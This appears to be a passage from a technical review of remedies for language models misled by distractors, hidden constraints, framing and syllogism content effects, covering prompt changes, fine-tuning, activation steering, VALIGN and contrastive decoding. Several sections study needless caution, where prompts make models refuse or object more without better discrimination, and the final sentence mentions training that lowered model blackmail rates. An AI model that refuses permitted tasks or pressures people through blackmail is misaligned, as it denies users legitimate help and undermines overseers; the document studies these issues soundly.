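The 6.7% is about the same as the variation between repeated runs of one prompt, as expected, because the two prompts now contained the same text. The standard form is therefore a dependable remedy once the probability has been converted, but the experiment doesn't test the conversion. Zhang and colleagues inserted the standard sentence into prepared prompts, while a real product would have to find the probability in a user's message and convert it correctly. A mistake in either step could do more harm than the framing.

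The standard sentence may also favour one answer because it mentions the positive outcome first. Reversing the order in half of the tests would show whether this matters. Zhang and colleagues warn that consistent advice can still be bad.

### Why the results for feasibility checks conflict

Wu and colleagues report large gains on SaliTrap, whose tasks are all impossible. They tested three additions to the prompt. The first was an instruction to check whether the tools, materials and conditions made the task possible, and to stop if they didn't. The second required a one-sentence verdict on feasibility before anything else. The third was a warning that the question might contain an impossible premise.

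| Addition | GLM-5.1 avoided the trap | GLM-5.1 never objected | DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided the trap | DeepSeek V4 Pro never objected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 27.1% | 13.4% | 43.0% |
| Check the prerequisites | 57.4% | 0.4% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Give a verdict first | 43.8% | 0.2% | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| Warning | 47.8% | 5.1% | 34.7% | 12.2% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who built HOB and CORE-100, found almost no benefit from similar prompts in *The Model Says Walk*. They tested three prompts on the matched pairs in CORE-100. One told the model to think step by step, another to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and the third to break the goal down into steps or resources. The table gives the change in selectivity, which is how much more often a model picks the constrained action when the constraint holds than when it doesn't.

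| Model | Think step by step | List conditions | Break down the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.009 | −0.019 | −0.056 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.001 | −0.044 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.013 | +0.027 | +0.010 |
| DeepSeek R1 | +0.004 | −0.010 | **+0.041** |

Only the improvement in bold remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Without it, 12 independent tests of useless prompts, each with a 5% risk of a false positive, would produce at least one false positive about 46% of the time.

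DeepSeek R1's improvement seems real but small. The model chose the constrained action 3.3 percentage points more often when the constraint applied and 0.9 points less often when it didn't.

**How caution can look like better reasoning.** Suppose a model chooses driving in 70% of runs when the car has to be at the destination ($p_A$) and in 10% when it doesn't ($p_R$). A new prompt raises these figures to 90% and 30%. Accuracy on the questions with the constraint has risen by 20 points, but the model now also drives unnecessarily 20 points more often. The change in selectivity is

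$$\Delta S = \Delta p_A - \Delta p_R = 0.20 - 0.20 = 0$$

Listing conditions had a similar effect on GPT-5.4, but with almost no gain to offset the harm. The model chose the constrained action 0.4 points more often when the constraint applied and 4.9 points more often when it didn't. The clearest case is a fourth prompt, which told models to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable. Li and colleagues analysed it separately because it hints at the difference they were testing. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 chose the constrained action 31 points more often when the constraint didn't apply, while its accuracy on questions with the constraint barely changed.

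Caution lowers selectivity most when a model already notices nearly all constraints. Suppose a prompt raises the log-odds of the constrained action by 1 in every question. If $p_A$ was 0.96 and $p_R$ was 0.12, they rise to about 0.98 and 0.27, so selectivity falls by about 0.13. If $p_A$ was 0.70 and $p_R$ was 0.10, they rise to about 0.86 and 0.23, so selectivity rises by about 0.03. A small gain in selectivity therefore doesn't prove that the model is reasoning better.

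The gains on SaliTrap may also come from greater caution. The prompts made the two models object to impossible tasks more often, but the models may not have become better at telling impossible tasks from possible ones.

The tasks may explain part of the conflict, because the models also had much more room to improve on SaliTrap than on CORE-100. GLM-5.1 avoided only a quarter of the SaliTrap traps without help, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 already chose correctly in every run on CORE-100 when the constraint applied. This can't explain everything, because GPT-5.4 missed about half of the presence constraints, such as the car having to be at the car wash, and none of the prompts noticeably helped. All four models also had room to reduce their unnecessary caution.

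The required behaviour differs too. SaliTrap asks for a plan, and GLM-5.1 often noticed the problem but wrote the plan anyway. The most successful addition told the model not to continue if the premise was false. Part of its benefit may therefore come from permission to refuse, which doesn't help a model choose between walking and driving. When GLM-5.1 had to give a verdict first, it almost always objected, but it avoided the trap in only 44% of cases. In most of the other cases, it presumably mentioned the problem and carried on.

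The reply format may matter just as much. CORE-100 requires the choice on the first line, so a model that doesn't reason before it replies has to choose before it can list any conditions. Jo blames this same answer-first order for the template's failure. This explanation fits the result for DeepSeek R1, which always reasons first and was the only model to improve significantly. But GPT-OSS-120B is also a reasoning model, and its selectivity did not improve.

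Li and colleagues' results on HOB, which allows free-text replies, give this explanation some support. Listing conditions raised GPT-5.4's score from 65.8% to 74.8%. Its score rose by 10.6 points on questions with the constraint and 12.1 points on those without it, so greater caution can't explain the improvement. Llama 4 Scout's overall score also rose, by 6.6 points, but it fell by 9.9 points on questions with the constraint and rose by 29.8 points on those without it. The prompt made this model less cautious and worse on the questions it was meant to help with.

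HOB has its own weaknesses. A question counts as correct only if all ten runs are right, which makes small improvements look large. If all questions were equally hard, a rise from 65.8% to 74.8% would mean single-run accuracy had risen only from about 96% to 97%. The AI grader was also less reliable on questions without the constraint. Li and colleagues conclude that they can't attribute the disagreement between their two benchmarks to a single factor.

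Both sets of results can be correct. SaliTrap shows that a feasibility check makes some models reject impossible tasks more often, while CORE-100 shows that three short prompts barely improved selectivity in a forced choice. CORE-100 tested only one wording of each prompt, and its intervals are wide enough to include modest benefits. For Claude Opus 4.6, listing conditions could have improved selectivity by as much as 0.10.

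A better comparison would use the same models and prompts for both kinds of task and have the models give their answer last. Each impossible task would also need a possible counterpart. For example, if the impossible task is to carry sand in an open funnel, the counterpart could use a bucket. A good prompt would make the model reject the funnel and still calculate the number of trips with the bucket.

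### Choosing a remedy and checking it

The change to the prompt should depend on the error found in testing. If the model uses a distractor in its calculation, the easiest fix to try first is an instruction to ignore irrelevant text, and the next is to rewrite the prompt. If the model misses a precondition, the prompt should state the goal first. If its advice changes with the wording of a probability, the prompt should give probabilities in a standard form. If it plans impossible tasks, the prompt should tell it to check the premise and stop if it is false.

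The check needs both cases where the association misleads and cases where it is right. For the tyre problem, a case where it is right could be a trip to the garage to collect a receipt, since walking is fine for that. A check of an instruction to ignore irrelevant text should include problems where a similar-looking detail changes the answer. Otherwise, a model that had learned to ignore useful facts would seem to have improved.

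The tester then runs every case with the old and new prompts and counts how many answers change from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. As Wu and colleagues show, the change in accuracy is the share of cases the new prompt corrects minus the share it spoils. A gain of 10 points may mean that the new prompt corrected 10% of cases and spoiled none, or that it corrected 30% and spoiled 20%.

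How often the association misleads in real use matters as well. Let $w$ be the share of real requests in which it does, $g$ the gain in accuracy on those requests and $h$ the loss on all others. If both kinds of error are equally costly, the remedy is worthwhile when

$$w\,g > (1-w)\,h$$

If a prompt change gains 20 points on requests where the association misleads the model and loses 2 points on the rest, it helps overall only when more than one request in 11 is misleading. Below that rate, the change makes the product worse, even if it does very well on a set of trick questions. The threshold is lower if missing a constraint is much more harmful than being needlessly cautious.

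Anyone who tries several prompt wordings should use one set of cases to choose between them and a different set to measure how well the chosen wording works. Zhang and colleagues used eight scenarios for development and kept the other 32 for testing.

The final test has to use the product's full prompt, including its style rules, word limits and typical user profiles. If that prompt asks for the answer first, the tester should also try a version that asks for the reasoning first. The software can hide the reasoning from the user if the reply needs to be short. Jo's template worked perfectly in a ten-line prompt but failed in a sixty-line one, so the test is worth repeating whenever someone adds instructions or switches to a new model.

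## Changing the model to reduce the effect

Anyone with access to a model's weights can train it further or alter its internal activity while it answers. Nearly all experiments with these methods used models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, so their results are weak evidence about the largest models.

### Practice on problems with distractors

Yang and colleagues used the program behind GSM-DC to generate 30,000 maths problems, each with a worked solution that uses only the relevant quantities. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 1B on different versions of these problems, which had up to 15 steps. The table shows how often the models got every step right.

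| Distractors in training | Test with distractors | Test without distractors | Longer test problems, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9% | 82.0% | 13.2% |
| Few | 64.8% | 67.3% | 6.9% |
| Medium number | 65.8% | 69.4% | 7.2% |
| Many | 78.0% | 82.3% | 18.6% |
| Mixture | 73.2% | 78.1% | 15.3% |

Training on many distractors more than doubled the score on problems with distractors and did not lower it on problems without them. Training on only a few distractors lowered the score on problems without them by about 15 points, so a mild version of this training can do harm. Yang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety, but their training mixture varied the number of distractors and not the kind.

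The paper calls the longer problems "out-of-distribution", but their distractors still come from the same templates, so the experiment doesn't show whether the training would help with a sentence about cats or small kiwis. On these problems, using another model to score partial solutions and keep the best ones raised the top score from 18.6% to 24.2%, but required more computation per answer.

*Lost in the Noise* used more varied material and got a worse result from ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. These are Qwen3-4B's average scores on 11 benchmarks with added text:

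| Training | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.6 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 21.2 | 21.7 | 16.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, correct answers rewarded | 38.1 | 39.2 | 31.5 |
| The same, with a reward for finding the helpful information | 44.7 | 40.8 | 33.4 |

The study's explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases older abilities. Yang and colleagues were unlikely to notice such a loss, because they tested their models only on problems from the same generator that produced the training data.

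The extra reward for finding the helpful information appears to help most with random documents. The published average for that setting is 55.5, but the individual scores average 44.7. Most of the lead over the simpler reward that remains after this correction comes from one reasoning test, where the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4. The training data contained the same three kinds of distractor as the tests, though from different sources, so the results don't show whether the reward helps with new kinds.

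### Training on matched pairs

A model that misses a hidden constraint needs to learn to use the fact it overlooked, and training it to ignore distractions won't teach it that. The training data would need pairs of examples in which changing that fact changes the answer. For example, if someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash to get their car washed, the answer should be "drive" when the car is at home and "walk" when it is already at the car wash.

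Suppose a model can't tell the two prompts apart and answers "drive" with probability $q$ to both. Training lowers a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. With only the first prompt, the loss is $-\log q$, which falls to zero if the model always answers "drive". With both prompts, the average loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log q + \log(1-q)\right] \ge \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

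The model can get its loss below 0.69 only by using something that differs between the prompts. That difference should be the car's position, but it could also be prompt length, so the training pairs need the same careful editing as Li and colleagues' test pairs.

No published study seems to have trained a model on such pairs, so the size of the gain is unknown. CORE-100 is too small to use for both training and testing. A good first experiment would train a model on pairs about heavy loads and closed shops, then measure its selectivity on presence constraints. A gain on these constraints, which were not in the training pairs, would mean that the model had learned more than how to handle a few kinds of errand.

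### Rewarding an abstract restatement

Gao, Bosselut and colleagues (2025), in *AbstRaL*, trained models to solve maths problems in symbols before putting in any numbers. Applied to the problem about Oliver's kiwis, the method would work like this:

1. Another model replaces the numbers with symbols, so that 44, 58, the 2 in "twice" and the five small kiwis become in0, in1, in2 and in3.
2. The trained model lists the sub-questions, quotes the symbols each one needs, and derives in0 + in1 + in2 × in0 = out0.
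3. A script extracts the derivation.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and gets 190.

For the training data, a larger model rewrote 6,386 school maths problems from GSM8K in this form. Fine-tuning on them took less than an hour, and the reinforcement learning that followed took three to five days on eight GPUs. A correct answer earned 2.5 points, and the derivation earned up to 1.5 more:

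$$r = 1.5\left(1 - \frac{D}{L}\right)$$

$D$ is the number of symbols that must be added, removed or replaced to match the reference derivation, and $L$ is the length of the longer derivation. A solution that leaves out Friday's kiwis would be missing two of nine symbols and score about 1.2 points instead of 4.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 1,319 problems, with and without an added irrelevant condition:

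| Model | Method | Original problems | With a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Eight worked examples in the prompt | 42.4% | 22.7% |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.0% | 15.2% |
| | AbstRaL | 46.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | Eight worked examples in the prompt | 91.8% | 76.3% |
| | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 93.4% | 81.5% |
| | AbstRaL | 89.2% | 82.3% |

The training problems had no added distractors, so here the gain did carry over to something the models had not practised. The gain was large for the small model. For the 7B model, there is little reason to prefer the abstract method, because ordinary reinforcement learning on GSM8K did almost as well on problems with distractors and four points better on problems without them.

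Deciding what each step needs before calculating seems to help most against distractors, and the symbols may not help. When Gao and colleagues kept the symbols but dropped the list of sub-questions and the quoted conditions, the 7B model's score with distractors fell to 66.8%, while its score on the original problems stayed at 88.6%. Stating the goal first helped in a similar way with the car wash question.

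### Steering the model's internal activity

Activation steering adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state as it processes a prompt, without changing the weights. Valentino, Kim and colleagues used it against content effects in syllogisms, where a believable conclusion can make an invalid argument seem valid (*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, 2025).

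They ran each model on 2,400 syllogisms, half of them believable and half not, and recorded the internal state $\phi$ at the last token, in a layer about three quarters of the way through the network. The steering vector $\Delta\phi$ is the average state when the model judged correctly minus the average state when it judged wrongly. For a new argument $x$, the steered state is

$$\tilde\phi(x) = \phi(x) + \alpha\,\Delta\phi$$

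where $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the push. The content effect in the table averages two kinds of gap in accuracy, between believable and unbelievable arguments and between valid and invalid ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Content effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8%, no gain | 17.5, no gain |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 |
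| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |

These results are for the best value of $\alpha$, which was apparently chosen on the test arguments, and that would inflate them. Valentino and colleagues also report accuracy divided by the content effect. This ratio rose by 468% for Qwen 2.5 7B, although the model's accuracy rose by only one point. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) warns that the ranking metric of a competition on the same problem is similarly oversensitive.

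Part of the improvement may also come from correcting a general tendency to answer "valid". On Llama 3.2 3B, a negative $\alpha$ mostly raised accuracy on valid arguments and a positive $\alpha$ mostly raised it on invalid ones, so a fixed $\alpha$ can offset this tendency. That alone would shrink the measured content effect, even if believability influenced the answers as much as before.

For models that a fixed push didn't help, Valentino and colleagues chose the direction separately for each argument. Their method, K-CAST, finds the stored training arguments with the most similar internal states, checks whether most of them were valid, and pushes accordingly. It raised Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%. But the model's task is to decide whether the argument is valid, so K-CAST in effect uses a separate classifier to read an answer from the internal state and then pushes the model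 towards it. This is good evidence that the model had information it wasn't using, but the method needs a large set of labelled examples of the same task.

*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) makes a similar argument about hidden constraints and proposes a strict test for any repair. Copying internal states from a prompt that states the constraint should restore the right answer, but it should not change the answer when the constraint has been removed.

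Some alternatives for syllogisms don't require steering. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reduces each argument to its logical structure, which removes any content that could seem believable or unbelievable. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports less content bias in small models trained on both ordinary and symbolic language.

### VALIGN

Hwang and colleagues developed VALIGN against the framings in FRAGILE, their benchmark of open dilemmas. It has three parts:

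- **Value anchoring** adds an instruction to the system prompt to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull and let core values guide the judgement.
- **Steering** adds a direction $\hat w$ to the internal state $h$. To find it, they asked the model which values it bases its decisions on and recorded its state about two thirds of the way through the network.
- **Projection** removes the directions in which framing moves the state. They subtracted the states for original prompts from those for vivid, plain, short-term and long-term versions, and kept the four main directions of change, $\hat v_1$ to $\hat v_4$.

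The new state is

$$h' = h^* - \sum_{i=1}^{4}(h^*\cdot \hat v_i)\,\hat v_i, \qquad h^* = h + \alpha\hat w$$

If the state is (3, 4) and framing acts along the first axis, projecting out that axis leaves (0, 4). This also removes any useful information along that axis.

| Set-up | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 28.6% | 21.9% | 32.3% |
| Instruction to be objective | 50.7% | 52.3% | 53.1% |
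| Value instruction in the system prompt only | 20.8% | 21.0% | 22.0% |
| VALIGN | 13.2% | 18.2% | 21.1% |

The figures are average flip rates. Hwang and colleagues report that simpler interventions, including step-by-step reasoning and steering in the style of Valentino and colleagues, made framing sensitivity worse. Their appendix contradicts this as a general claim, because a value instruction in the system prompt lowered the flip rate in all three models. For Qwen, the instruction lowered it by 10.3 points, compared with 11.2 for VALIGN, without changing the model's internal state.

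The increases in flip rate may come partly from the remedies themselves and not from stronger framing. Two unrelated sets of two-way decisions would give a flip rate near 50%, and even random noise in the internal state raised the rate only to about 36%. Hwang and colleagues note that the prompt remedies also shifted the models' original decisions.

Without projection, VALIGN on Llama let time framing flip 45.6% of decisions, more than with no remedy (30.2%). With projection restored and steering removed instead, time framing flipped 12.5%, slightly fewer than with the full method. Steering helped only against value-laden wording, and projection was needed partly to offset the harm steering did in other cases.

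VALIGN also reduced flips when Hwang and colleagues combined two framings or offered a third option, but these tests reused the same kinds of framing. On Llama, it brought the flip rate below the roughly 20% that plain paraphrases had caused without a remedy. The model may have become less responsive to all changes in wording, including changes that should affect its answer.

### Contrasting two predictions

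Contrastive decoding changes neither the weights nor the internal state. The software runs the model on the full prompt and on a version with part of it removed, then exaggerates the difference. If $c$ is the removed part and $x$ is the rest, the new logit of each possible next token $y$ is

$$z'(y) = (1+\lambda)\,z(y \mid c, x) - \lambda\,z(y \mid x)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. To counter an association, the removed part should be the task content, so that the shorter prompt reveals what the model would answer from the association alone.

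Suppose the shorter prompt contains only the distance and the question, and "walk" leads "drive" by 4 (all figures are invented). Adding the errand of washing the car cuts the lead to 1, so the model still chooses walking. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the new lead is $1.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 4 = -0.5$, and the model chooses driving.

If the errand is instead to buy a gift card at the car wash, the lead falls to 1.5 because the place still suggests cars. The new lead is 0.25 with $\lambda = 0.5$, so the model correctly chooses walking, but it is −1 with $\lambda = 1$, so the model wrongly chooses driving. $\lambda$ must be tuned on both halves of matched pairs, or the model will favour the less obvious answer even when it is wrong.

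The formula can also boost nonsense tokens. With $\lambda = 1$, a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001 when the task content is present gets a hundredfold boost. The software should therefore consider only tokens that are reasonably likely under the full prompt. The method needs access to the logits and two runs of the model for every token. Someone also has to decide which part of the prompt to remove, which is hard to automate for messages from real users.

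### The cost of suppressing associations

Associations are usually right. If someone asks for a dinner menu and mentions that their sister is a vegetarian, they haven't said that she is coming to dinner, but a good answer leaves out meat. A model trained to discard anything the question doesn't mention might include it.

Valentino and colleagues came closest to measuring this drawback. They used Rulebreakers, which tests whether a model can tell when formal logic leads to a conclusion that conflicts with the facts. In an invented example, Anna is in Paris or in France, and she isn't in France. It follows logically that she is in Paris, which is impossible because Paris is in France. Steering lowered Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on this test from 92.0% to 85.6% but left Qwen 2.5 7B's at 88.2%. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, Gemma fell from 62.2% to 52.2%, while Qwen and Llama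 3.2 1B improved by three to four points. All three models also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary web text, with perplexity (higher is worse) rising by 2% to 4% for Llama and Qwen and by 9% to 12% for Gemma.

AbstRaL did not lower either Qwen model's scores on 11 other sets of maths problems or on general tests of knowledge and reasoning, and it raised the 7B model's score on the reasoning test BBH by about 11 points, to 54.8%. Gao and colleagues also read the 35 problems that this model had solved with worked examples but failed after the training, and attributed every failure to a small misunderstanding, such as reading "go up to" as "go up by". Their benchmarks don't isolate cases like the vegetarian sister, where an apparently stray remark should change the answer.

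VALIGN's steadier decisions were not reliably more accurate on the two tasks where Hwang and colleagues measured accuracy. In conflicts between social roles, VALIGN raised Qwen's accuracy under time framing by 16.5 points but lowered Llama's by 14.3, and under value-laden wording it lowered Mistral's by 18.8. The researchers suggest that the model's own values may conflict with the obligations it has to weigh in the task. In medical triage, accuracy rose in every case, by up to 8.2 points, but only to between 46% and 54%, about as accurate as guessing between two patients.

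The published scores for distractor training mostly don't measure this drawback. Yang and colleagues tested problems without distractors, but only maths problems from their own generator. The training results in *Lost in the Noise* cover many more abilities, but every prompt contained added text that was useless by design, so a model that learned to ignore all added text would not score any lower. A fairer test would include some prompts where the added text holds the answer. A similar test would be useful for Anthropic's training on stories and reasons, which lowered rates of blackmail but could also make a model slower to recognise a real emergency.
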